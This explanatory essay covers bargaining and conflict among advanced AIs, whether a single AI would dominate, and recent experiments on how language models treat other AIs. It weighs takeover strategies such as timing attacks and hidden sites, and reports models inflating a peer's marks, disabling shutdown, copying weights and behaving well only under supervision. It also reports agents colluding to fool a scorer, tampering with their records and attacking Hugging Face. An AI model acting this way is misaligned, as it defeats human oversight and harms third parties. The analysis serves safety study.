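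| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 60, 40 | 51, 49 |
| A binds itself | 69, 31 | 50, 30 |

If B is flexible, A gains 9 units by binding itself. If B has bound itself, A loses 1 unit by doing the same. So A does better by binding itself unless it thinks B is more than 90% likely to do so. The same is true for B. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to bind itself, both bind themselves and they fight.

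An AI may not benefit from reading the other's code first. If A reads B's code and finds that B has bound itself, A's best response is to accept 51%. If B knows that A will read its code before deciding, B has a reason to bind itself immediately. A may then prefer not to look, or may bind itself before it has learned much about B. This is called a commitment race, and it can push AIs into making their most permanent decisions when they know least about each other.

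Clifton noted that more credible commitments could also embolden AIs to make more threats, and that this could increase the total losses from conflict.

*Boomerang*, a protocol proposed on an online forum, would make commitments binding only after a compulsory delay. Each participant then confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make this decision depend on what the others decide. A and B would have time to notice that 69% and 49% add up to more than the whole star system. The protocol is meant to prevent only some of these clashes, and it requires the AIs to respect the delay. An AI that could secretly bind itself in some other way would have an advantage over those that waited.

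### Making failed bargains less harmful

A and B could also make a clash less destructive without first agreeing on a fair division. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, in which the parties restrict their commitments in a way guaranteed to leave none of them worse off.

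Suppose A and B agree that if their demands clash, they will draw lots for the star system instead of fighting, with a 60% chance for A and a 40% chance for B. They otherwise bargain as they would have without the agreement. If they would have settled, they reach the same settlement. If they would have fought, A now gets 60 units on average instead of 50, and B gets 40 instead of 30. Each can see that the agreement can't leave it worse off on average, even without knowing how likely a war was.

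The difficulty is that an AI is more willing to refuse a demand if refusing leads to drawing lots instead of war. Suppose A has committed to demanding 69%. B would accept the remaining 31% to avoid a war worth 30, but it would refuse if that led to drawing lots, which is worth 40. A would then get 60 instead of 69, so the agreement would leave it worse off. The agreement is safe for A only if B bargains as though refusing would still lead to war, and A can check that B will do so. Clifton noted that the method relies on strong abilities to make commitments and disclose information.

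A related proposal, called a surrogate goal, aims to reduce the harm from threats. Designers could make an AI treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulate clouds, as seriously as a threat against what its owners value. An extorter could then get the same concessions by threatening to simulate clouds, and if the AI refused and the extorter carried out the threat, nobody would suffer. However, the extorter has to believe that the AI cares about clouds, or it will threaten what the owners value instead.

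*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that use commitments others can verify afterwards. This could make inspection easier, since checking what B did may be simpler than proving what it will do. But A would find out only after B had broken its promise, so the check would deter B only if A, or other AIs acting with it, were still strong enough to leave B worse off for breaking it.

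## One dominant AI or many

Inspections and binding promises can make a rival less dangerous, but rarely harmless. The third premise of the 2012 argument was that an AGI living with the remaining danger will eventually lose, so a singleton is the stable outcome. Whether this is true depends on how the danger changes over time.

### How small risks add up

If an AGI, A, has a 1% chance each year of losing everything to a rival, it has a 37% chance of surviving a century, as with the 100 challenges considered earlier, and about a 0.004% chance of surviving a millennium. If the yearly risk starts at 1% but halves every decade, A has about an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. The risks add up to about 10% in the first decade, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third, and so on, so the total never passes 20%.

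The risk can also fall too slowly for A to survive forever, but fast enough for A to last a very long time. In the last row of this table, the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on.

| Yearly risk | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives a million years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 | 0 |
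| Halves every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 87% | 0 |

In the last case A is certain to lose eventually, because these fractions add up without limit. But A is more likely to last a million years than an AGI whose risk halves every decade. The prospect of eventual defeat therefore gives A a reason to act only if defeat is likely to come before A has finished what it wants to do.

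Suppose A's project takes a thousand years, and an attempt to become a singleton ends in either complete safety or destruction. If the yearly risk stays at 1%, A should make the attempt even with a 1% chance of success. If the risk halves every decade, A should try only if its chance of success is above 82%. Complete safety is also unrealistic. If a singleton had a 0.1% chance each year of a fault that disabled it, with no other AI left to restart it, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting the thousand years.

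### Arms, distance and treaties

A could try to reduce the risk by arming itself, but if its rivals arm at the same rate, the risk may stay the same or even rise. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drew on cybersecurity research suggesting that small investments favour attackers and large ones may favour defenders. Suppose A's software has 20 flaws, and A and an attacker each find one at random. A repairs the one it found, but the attack fails only if the attacker found the same one, which has a 5% chance. If each side finds 19, the attack still succeeds 95% of the time, because the attacker has probably found the one flaw that A missed. Once A has repaired all 20, no attack of this kind works. But an AI that keeps rewriting itself also keeps adding new flaws, so it may never repair them all.

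Spreading out could work faster. If an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each of A's hidden sites, and finding one doesn't help it find another, it has a 35% chance of finding all of them if there are ten, but only about a 0.003% chance if there are 100. An AI that kept adding sites could therefore be in the second row of the table. The calculation fails if all the sites run the same software and one flaw disables them together. A could also survive on a few hidden machines without enough power to do anything it cares about.

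Treaties reduce the risk from the AIs that sign them. If ten AIs each have a 0.1% chance a year of breaking the treaty and starting a war, the total risk is about 1% a year, and with 20 AIs, about 2%. So the total risk would grow if people or AIs kept building new AIs, even if every signatory became slightly more reliable. To prevent this, the treaty would have to control who may build new AIs. A joint body that could enforce such a rule on everyone would itself be a singleton.

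### Becoming a singleton by force

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave two main reasons for expecting a singleton. An AI that improves itself quickly could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, before any rival caught up, and it would then probably use that lead. The United States did not conquer the world when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949. But people in that position may fear the risks, disagree among themselves or be satisfied with what they have, while an AI might have none of these inhibitions.

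Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled how large a lead one AI needs over another to end up alone. AI A finishes its development first and prepares an attack, while AI B prepares a defence as soon as it can. A ends up alone if its attack takes less time than B's lag and defence combined. If A needs about 30 days to attack, B is about 15 days behind, and B's defence takes about 3 days, B is safe with about 12 days to spare. Even if each estimate could be off by a few days, A has only about a 0.3% chance of ending up alone. If B is about 60 days behind and the attack takes about 6 days, A is almost certain to succeed.

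In this model, the time an AI takes to develop makes no difference, because it delays the attack and the defence equally. A's rapid progress helps it only if its lead is long compared with the time an attack takes. In the AI Futures Project scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two companies are each one month behind the leader. With that lead, any attack that takes less than a month would succeed, however fast the others' defences were.

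A may also decide not to attack. Suppose A values being the only AI at 100 units and coexisting with B at 40. If a failed attack would still leave A with 40, A loses nothing by trying and should attack at any odds. If failure would leave A with 20 because B stopped trading with it, A needs at least a 25% chance of success to justify attacking. If failure would leave A with nothing, it needs at least a 40% chance.

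Attacking is less attractive when there are more rivals. If A has a 90% chance of defeating each of nine rivals, it has only a 39% chance of defeating them all, and less if it has to divide its forces. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has reason to build defences first, because another AI may already be preparing to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concluded that a single dominant AI is less likely if there are many AIs and none knows its place in the race. The AIs in their model can attack, defend or pursue other projects, but they can't offer each other a settlement.

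### Becoming a singleton by agreement

AIs that can negotiate might form a singleton without a war, for example by merging their goals. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that competing AIs might pool their knowledge of the world and negotiate a shared utility function, much as people cooperate in politics and business. The AIs could also remain separate and hand their weapons to a body they all control. Either arrangement would end the yearly risk of war among its members, but only if they couldn't break away.

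*Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, warns that AIs with one shared utility function would repeat the failures of Soviet central planning. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022) replies that a shared goal doesn't require a central planner. A company that gives its employees shares comes close to having a single goal, profit, and may trust them more and so supervise them less. Similarly, a single dominant AI could let many of its parts try competing strategies.

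As the 2012 questioner pointed out, becoming a singleton may also take too many resources or conflict with an AI's values. Suppose A could have 40% of the available matter by coexisting with others, with an 82% chance of keeping it. Coexisting would then give A about 33% of the matter on average. If A has a 50% chance of taking everything, but would then have to use 30% of it to watch for new rivals, trying to take over would give A 35% on average. If watching would use 40%, the average falls to 30%, and A does better to coexist.

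An AI's values can rule out one way of becoming a singleton without ruling out others. One example from the exchange was an AI with a rule against moving people into a simulation without their noticing. It could still get people out of the way by other methods. Similarly, an AI with a rule against using force could still join a singleton by agreement. Only an AI that wants other AIs to remain independent, or that values something a singleton would destroy, has a reason to refuse a singleton formed by either force or agreement.

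### A battle royale

If no AI becomes a singleton early, several may try later. According to one pessimistic argument, AGIs in a world with many of them would fight until only one was left. A paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser can't both fill the universe, so each is a mortal threat to the other. Even an AI's own update could be its enemy. If version 1 wants blue paperclips and version 2 wants red ones, version 1 loses everything it values when its makers replace it.

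Each AI must then decide when to attack. Waiting gives it time to prepare, but also gives rivals time to appear. Suppose an AI must first overpower humanity and then win a war against the other AIs, in which every AI has an equal chance. Its overall chance of success is its chance against humanity divided by the number of AIs. The table compares two AIs that each start with a 1% chance against humanity and no rivals.

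| | Now | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance against humanity doubles yearly, number of AIs grows by 50% a year | 1% | 2.4% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Chance against humanity grows by 50% a year, number of AIs doubles yearly | 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The fast-improving AI does best if it waits between six and seven years, until it is certain to defeat humanity, and then attacks. The slow one's prospects only get worse, so it should attack at once, even though it will probably fail. If most early AIs were like the slow one, people would see many failed attacks before a successful one. An AI might also try to slow the arrival of rivals, for example by causing a disaster with another company's AI to frighten people into building fewer.

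The argument depends on the assumption that only one AI can get anything. But if ten paperclip-style maximisers would lose something by fighting, they could do better by dividing the universe, just as two could. The argument is therefore persuasive for early AGIs that can't make reliable promises, but much less so for AGIs that can.

### Fear of a posse

*Defect or Cooperate* describes how AIs might keep the peace even if each would prefer to have everything. In its example, a paperclip maximiser called Clippy is one of ten AIs of similar strength and controls a tenth of their computers. It can cooperate and keep its tenth, or try to seize the rest. If it tries, the other nine join forces against it and destroy it unless it wins. Clippy also gets nothing if another AI succeeds in seizing everything.

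The essay assumes that if the posse stops 99% of attempts to seize all the computers, Clippy has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 99% chance of keeping its 10% share by cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 9.9% of the computers on average, and an attempt is worth 1%. If the posse stops 90% of attempts, cooperation is worth 9% and an attempt 10%, so Clippy might try. If it stops only half, cooperation is worth 5% and an attempt 50%, so every AI whose values allow it will attack at once.

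The share of attempts the posse must stop also depends on what Clippy expects the other AIs to do. If Clippy is sure that none of them will attack, the posse needs to stop only slightly more than 90% of attempts. If Clippy expects each of the other nine to make one attempt, the posse must stop about 94%, because even then there is a more than 40% chance that one of those attempts succeeds and Clippy loses its share without having attacked. An AI that can show it is content with its share therefore makes the others safer too.

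Clippy can be patient because most of the material it wants is beyond Earth. The essay measures Clippy's success in paperclip-years (one paperclip existing for one year). Turning the Earth's crust into paperclips would yield about 10²⁰ of them, the solar system about 10³⁰, and the Milky Way about 10⁴⁰. The AIs could cooperate to leave the Earth and then head for different stars, where nobody would interfere with them.

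The peace is most at risk just before the AIs leave, because one that gets away first escapes the others that would punish it. The essay compares Clippy to a banker who breaks the rules on risk if he expects to retire out of reach of fines before he is caught. For the peace to last until departure, the AIs would have to leave together or be able to pursue any that left early.

A commenter on the essay doubted that there was any reliable way to kill an AI. Another pointed out that fear of punishment works fairly well among people, but that people are fragile, have limited lifespans and can't improve themselves much. An AI with copies at hidden sites has less to fear from other AIs that band together to punish it, so the sites that protect peaceful AIs from attack also protect aggressors.

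### Living side by side

A more hopeful argument begins with nature, where powerful species rarely try to exterminate each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. One explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys make rodents easier for the wolves to catch. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but people usually swim somewhere else. Companies and criminal gangs also often look for new markets instead of destroying their competitors.

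Avoiding rivals is attractive because destroying them tends to get harder as more are destroyed. The easiest targets go first, and the survivors hide, adapt and retaliate. Greater intelligence would make an AI better at destroying others, but also better at trading with them and finding resources nobody else wants. According to this argument, there is no reason to expect greater intelligence to make an AI favour destruction over the alternatives.

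The examples come from species that still exist, so they leave out the species that lost. People have wiped out many species unintentionally by clearing forests. Trade protects a weaker partner only while it has something the stronger side can't make for itself. Avoiding a rival works only if there is somewhere else to go. Two AIs that each control a small part of one star system can expand in different directions, but two that want to use all the matter in the universe will eventually meet.

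### When others can join in

With three AIs, a war between two of them also matters to the third. Suppose A has 40 units of strength and B and C have 30 each. If A could defeat B quickly and take over its machines, it would have perhaps 60 units and could defeat C next. C therefore has a strong reason to help B, and together they have 60 units to A's 40. If A expects C to help B, it has a reason not to attack.

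C might prefer to wait, because if A and B fight a long war and each loses 20 units, C will be the strongest of the three. C is more likely to wait when A and B are evenly matched, and more likely to intervene when A would win quickly. The possibility that C will wait also discourages A and B from going to war, because even the winner might be too weak to resist C.

If there are more AIs, each can leave the fighting to the others. Suppose it takes any six of Clippy's nine neighbours to stop it. Each would rather be one of the three that don't fight, but if four don't fight, Clippy wins. Conditional commitments could help. For example, each AI could commit to fighting if at least five others made the same commitment.

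A and B could also attack C and divide its 30 units equally. A would then have 55 and B 45. But B would have lost the only other AI that could help it against A, so B might be safer with C alive. B no longer has this reason to spare C if A and B can make unbreakable promises to each other.

### What this means for people

People could be in C's position. If there are many AIs, at least a few might side with people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compared a single superintelligence that has a 10% chance of sharing human values with a large population in which 10% of superintelligences share them. They judged the population safer, because people would have some powerful advocates and could join coalitions. But they added that people might die as bystanders in long wars between AIs.

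Their comparison works best if the AIs' values are independent of each other. If ten AIs each have a separate 10% chance of sharing human values, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. If all ten come from the same training method and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 10%. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* calls it wildly optimistic to expect the mistakes in different AIs' values to be mostly unrelated. Hibbard saw a dilemma. He thought the effects of competition between superintelligences were very hard to predict, but a single one would have absolute power over humanity, and its owners would be tempted to abuse it.

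Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that a balance of power among AGIs would not save people. He thought superintelligences could make deals by reasoning about each other's code, but people couldn't take part because they couldn't reason reliably about that code. He expected that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. He also thought people were not on course to give AIs the intended goals in time on the first critical try, and that having many AGIs wouldn't make up for failing. He didn't claim the task was impossible in principle, given a century and unlimited retries.

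*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* responds to a plan to create several AGIs at once and play them off against each other. The plan relies on the AGIs being enemies. AGIs whose goals conflict with people's will probably also have goals that conflict with each other's, but rivals can cooperate against a weaker party. European powers often fought each other, yet they divided most of Africa with little fighting among themselves.

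*Gaming the Future* is much more hopeful, proposing that a variety of AIs could check and balance each other as the branches of government do under the US constitution. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* objects that the constitution works partly because politicians can collude only to a limited extent. AIs might exchange complex ideas directly, settle a contract in seconds, and refuse to deal with a person who missed a deadline by five seconds. The essay compares humans to cats, which are good at getting fed but have no say when humans agree to sterilise them.

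A weaker group can still do well if others trust its promises. The essay notes that the Amish, a religious community that avoids much modern technology, can negotiate lower medical fees because their promise not to sue is credible: any member who sued would have to leave the community. People might similarly get better terms from AIs by making promises that AIs could check. People may also have some time, because the essay doubts that AGIs of roughly human ability could cooperate as closely as Yudkowsky expects.

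During that time, people could make collusion harder with several safeguards that the essay attributes to the engineer Eric Drexler. They would have some AIs compete to propose answers and others criticise them, so that a single honest critic could expose a deception. They would also give each AI only the information it needs and stop it from remembering earlier tasks, which would make long conspiracies difficult. The essay estimates a 50% chance that these ideas would provide enough time to find a more stable solution, and warns that developers may not use them unless they worry about collusion.

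In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) argued that competition could protect people even from superintelligences that don't care about them. In his model, people produce zinc, which a superintelligence wants for paperclips and is strong enough to steal. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival's territory, but they stay if it takes only part. This creates a "market for theft", in which superintelligences attract people by stealing less.

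Suppose the local superintelligence gets 100 units of zinc this year by taking everything, but only 10 in each later year because people have left. If it takes a moderate share, it gets 30 every year. It does better to take the moderate share as long as it values next year's zinc at least 78% as much as this year's. Patience therefore favours restraint here, whereas in the earlier example it favoured seizing B's data centre because the hardware would have kept producing for A.

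If the superintelligences collude, people can't leave one for another. Thompson argued that a patient monopolist would still leave them enough to keep working, as a ruler taxes subjects instead of ruining them. If it had only one chance to take anything, people could produce just enough for themselves and offer to make more if it paid in advance. He concluded that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the superintelligence, they can't leave, and it is impatient, all at the same time. He acknowledged that people might survive as slaves, though a patient owner would have reason to feed and educate them.

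All these protections fail if people's work is no longer worth the resources they use, as happened with horses. If the superintelligence could replace the zinc miners with its own machines and get 40 units a year, it would do better to take everything, however patient it was. Rival superintelligences might then race to take people's territory instead of competing for their work.

Whether people expect one dominant AI or many also affects how they build the first AGIs. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes what a developer that cares about safety should do if a singleton is coming and its initial values will settle the future. The developer should try to build the singleton first, giving up only as much safety as it must to win. But if it can't see how close its competitors are, it may give up far more than necessary. If several AIs can coexist, arriving second is less disastrous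 and developers have less reason to take such risks. Hibbard warned, however, that companies and nations on the verge of building a superintelligence may cut corners just to have one of their own.

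## How today's AI systems treat other AI systems

Nobody has yet built AIs with settled goals of their own and the power to fight for them. But language models already work in large groups and evaluate each other's output, and researchers have begun to test what these models do when another AI's survival or success depends on them.

### Protecting another AI from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models on office tasks that would lead to the shutdown of another AI, the "peer", if the model did them honestly. In one task, the model marks 20 of the peer's answers, which are bad enough to fail, and the company retires any AI that fails. In another, the model has to free up space on a server that the company will soon switch off. The server holds the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

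The model also sees a company record that rates its past working relationship with the peer at 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. The model is not instructed to protect anyone. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, stressed this in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) and said the model learned about the peer from documents it read while working.

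All eight models nevertheless acted to save the peer in some runs. They inflated its marks, turned off the shutdown mechanism, behaved honestly only when they expected supervision, or moved the weights to another machine. They did this more often for cooperative peers, and the rate reached 99% in some conditions. They sometimes protected a peer even when they recognised it as uncooperative.

The 99% is the highest rate among up to 144 combinations of eight models, six tasks and three kinds of peer, so it is a poor guide to the typical rate. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, also refused the task openly because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal protects the peer for the moment too, but a supervisor can overrule it much more easily than a false mark.

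The presence of another AI can also make a model more likely to protect itself. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes an experiment in which four models faced decisions about shutdown. GPT-4o protected itself in 1% of runs without a peer and 43% of runs with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. The models' behaviour ranged from overriding the shutdown to refusing on principle to complying fully.

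Moving a peer's weights to safety protects only the peer's existence, while giving it a false passing score also keeps it in use. Neither action puts the model at much risk from the peer, because the peers in these tasks are about to be helpless and don't compete with the model for anything. Even the peer with a score of 2.1 works badly with the model but doesn't threaten it. The tasks therefore don't test whether a model would put its own safety first, and a model that protected every one of these peers might still act against an AI that threatened it.

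### Whether models favour AIs over people

Another team repeated the core experiments later in 2026 with five of the eight models. In most tasks, the models again protected a peer more when it was more cooperative. Protection rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team then reran Gemini 3 Flash with its own unchanged setup and couldn't reproduce its published figures either. Google may have changed the model in the meantime.

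How much the differences mean depends on the number of runs, which the replication reports inconsistently. Its main text gives 50 runs for each combination of model, task and peer, but an appendix gives 100 and attributes the 50 to the original study. *When AI Models Quietly Protect Each Other From Shutdown* (2026), an audio discussion of the original, puts that study's number at roughly 100, so the appendix has probably swapped the two columns. With 100 original runs and 50 new ones, two rates near 50% can easily differ by as much as 17 points by chance. Chance could therefore easily explain a gap of 10 points, but is less likely to explain one of more than 20.

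The replication also compared the AI peer with a human employee who was in the same working relationship and would be fired after a low mark. Across the four models tested, protection of the AI did not differ significantly from protection of the human. In their own reports, the models described a person in at least 99.8% of the runs with a human, so they hadn't simply overlooked the change.

The experiment found that the models protected AIs and people with the same record at similar rates. This weakens the idea that the models act out of solidarity with other AIs, because solidarity should make them protect an AI more than a person. A general reluctance to harm a colleague would produce similar rates for both. Language models learn from human writing, including stories in which decent people hesitate to get a colleague fired, and the experiment's tasks closely resemble those stories.

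The AI also stood to lose more than a sacked employee, who can find another job, because an AI whose weights disappear may be gone for good. A model that specially valued the existence of AIs would have had an extra reason to protect the peer. The equal rates suggest that the model had no such reason, or that extra concern for people happened to cancel it out.

The comparison can't rule out a modest preference for AIs. With 50 runs on each side, two rates near 50% must differ by about 20 points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Combining several tasks narrows this margin, but the team tested only one of the three ways a model could learn about its colleague. A model that marks other AIs too generously is also a poor supervisor of them, even if it would be equally generous to people.

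The replication also compared five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters (another word for weights). Larger models tended to protect peers less, though the decline wasn't steady. The smallest model looked up its history with the peer in only about 46% of runs, but a one-sentence reminder raised that to about 99%.

More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more, but it made Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 protect them less. In 99% of Kimi K2.5's misaligned runs, its written reasoning acknowledged a conflict with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead, so misunderstanding doesn't explain its behaviour.

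The team also followed a small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of misaligned actions stayed between about 15% and 18%, but the model moved weights less often and became more likely to behave well only under supervision. A developer who checked only whether the model moved weights could conclude that training had solved the problem.

### Cooperation in games

Unlike these office tasks, social dilemmas give a model a reason to compete with its peer. Each player gains by acting selfishly, but all of them lose if everyone does.

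In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The game lasts ten rounds, and the players know this from the start.

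In a ten-round game against an opponent that plays tit for tat, a player that always cooperates earns 30 points and one that always defects earns 14. A player that cooperates nine times and then defects earns 32, because the opponent has no later round in which to retaliate. If both players plan to defect in round ten, cooperating in round nine can't earn cooperation later, so both have a reason to defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Two players who apply it to every round always defect and earn only 10 points each.

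The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play a single round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth and final round, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds.

Affonso suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation in itself, but he acknowledged that it may just not reason backward from the final round. Its habits in earlier rounds account for most of its 57% cooperation rate in the final round. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in 57% of final rounds if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in the ninth. So it seems to have reciprocated in the final round much as it had in earlier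 ones.

Gemini 3 Pro behaved more like the AGI that cooperated in 99 of 100 dealings and cheated in one. In the game, though, both sides know when the last round is coming, whereas an AGI might be the only one to know that it will never need a partner again.

These results warrant caution. The nine most advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against simple fixed strategies such as tit for tat, and only once in each condition. The other 16, most of them cheaper models, also played against each other, so the difference in overall cooperation rates between the two groups partly reflects their different opponents. The trials reported for the two groups also add up to about 57,900, but the paper gives a total of 51,906.

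The models also played a bargaining game in which two players each demand a share of a sum, and both get nothing if their demands exceed the total. When the models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51%, and models that cooperated more in other games did not demand less. If both players demand 32%, 36% of the sum goes unclaimed, and if both demand 51%, they get nothing. An equal split is an obvious solution in this game, but two AIs with unequal chances of winning a war would have no such obvious solution.

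### Whether more capable models cooperate more

Larger models often cooperated more than smaller ones from the same developer. Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its four larger models about 70%, though the two groups faced different opponents. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than the small GPT-5 Nano.

Newer models did not consistently cooperate more than older ones. The cooperation rate of Google's models rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash, while that of OpenAI's fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or ability to reason did. A company that replaced one model with a more capable successor could therefore unintentionally get a much less cooperative agent.

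In several experiments, reasoning reduced cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested models that reason in writing before they answer. Groups with more of these models cooperated less and earned less over repeated rounds. Reasoning may have helped the models see the advantage of defecting, but it didn't help them avoid the larger loss that followed.

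*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found much the same in public goods games where players could also pay to reward or punish each other. Reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation, while models without explicit reasoning did better. Suppose four players have 10 units each, and the game doubles whatever they contribute and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 20. If one player keeps its 10 units, it ends up with 25 and the others with 15. A fine of 6 units would remove the advantage, but somebody has to give up units to impose it. The AIs that had to join forces against Clippy would face the same problem.

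But reasoning about another player can also help. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which models coordinated much better when they predicted the other player's move before choosing their own. Such predictions probably help most when both players want to match each other and the main risk is a misunderstanding. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player that correctly predicts cooperation also knows that it can do better by defecting.

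The record of past play also affects whether models cooperate. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time when it had no record of earlier rounds and answered without written reasoning. With a record of 80 rounds, it cooperated only 25% of the time. The decline was erratic, and results with a record of 40 rounds varied enormously between sets of runs. Memory should help an AI identify reliable partners, but it also preserves every past defection. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-4 would permanently stop cooperating after the other player defected once, even if that player went back to cooperating.

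In the same experiment on memory, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round, whatever the length of the record. When Affonso tested the model in a different version of the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time after its opponent had defected. This difference makes it doubtful that the model has a stable attitude to cooperation. A single game with a single wording can't establish how a model would treat other AIs in other situations.

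### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a large scale without anyone planning it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program using one particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but many found a way to leave each other messages. Some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

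Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

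The cooperation began because an estimated 30–40% of the ExploitGym tasks were accidentally impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. One of them posted a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 were exchanging ideas. They came to believe that an automated scorer would read the records of their actions and reject any answer obtained by cheating. They spent much of their effort working out how this scorer operated and how to fool it, and some tampered with parts of their own records.

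Most agents attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn more about the scorer. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most had several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
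| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. They had also delegated much of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was studying, so it may have exaggerated how generous or well organised the agents were.

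Still, the agents did more than pursue their own scores. They shared discoveries freely, and METR noticed no free-riding. Explicit trades were rare, but in one, two agents each agreed to run a monitoring process for the other. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but could give the others useful information.

Those sacrifices were often small, because many of the volunteers believed they had already failed. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment would end that chance but give 300 others an extra 0.1 percentage points each. The expected number of passes among the others would rise by 0.3 in total. The agent should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than a fifteenth of its own. One agent concluded that its chance was near zero anyway and that it was rational to give it up.

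Agents with more to lose were sometimes more careful. One proposed a risky kind of experiment and prepared to try it, but called it off after estimating the risk to its own task at more than 10%. Others gave in to pressure. When one agent hesitated to keep its promise, another told it that it had nothing left to lose and that the result could save hundreds. The hesitant agent appears to have gone ahead.

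### Trust among strangers

Many of these agents reacted to the message board with delight and started cooperating almost at once. They followed assignments from agents they had never dealt with before, and one coordinator issued hundreds of assignments. From the 2012 argument, one would expect the agents to be suspicious, since each was dealing with strangers that had evidently broken their instructions.

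An agent with an impossible task expected to fail anyway, so it had almost nothing to lose by trusting a hostile stranger. An AGI that expected to run for thousands of years would have much more to lose.

The agents developed some safeguards as their projects grew. They named an owner for some shared files and let others call for a pause or a veto. When the owner of one file stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown before replacing the file, and the owner later thanked that agent. In a less successful case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, took their silence as consent and went ahead.

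Anyone could post to the board under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another, which set off an unwanted action. On July 13, five days after the board began, some agents started signing their messages with cryptographic keys, which let others confirm that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. At least one recipient seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

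Signatures only partly solve the problem that program equilibrium is meant to solve. They can prove who made a promise, but not what the sender wants or whether it will keep the promise. The agents managed without such proof because they had little reason to deceive each other.

### Shared origin and a shared task

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Their similarity probably helped them cooperate. Agents often understood cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because the sender was another copy of the same model working on a similar task. They could also expect other agents to reason much as they did.

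The agents' similarity also let them share a mistake. Hundreds of them feared a check that OpenAI didn't run, and spent days trying to fool it. They had worked out how to generate the expected answers within hours of setting up the board, and METR believes that just submitting these would have earned full marks. A group of AIs with different training might have been more likely to include one that questioned whether the check existed.

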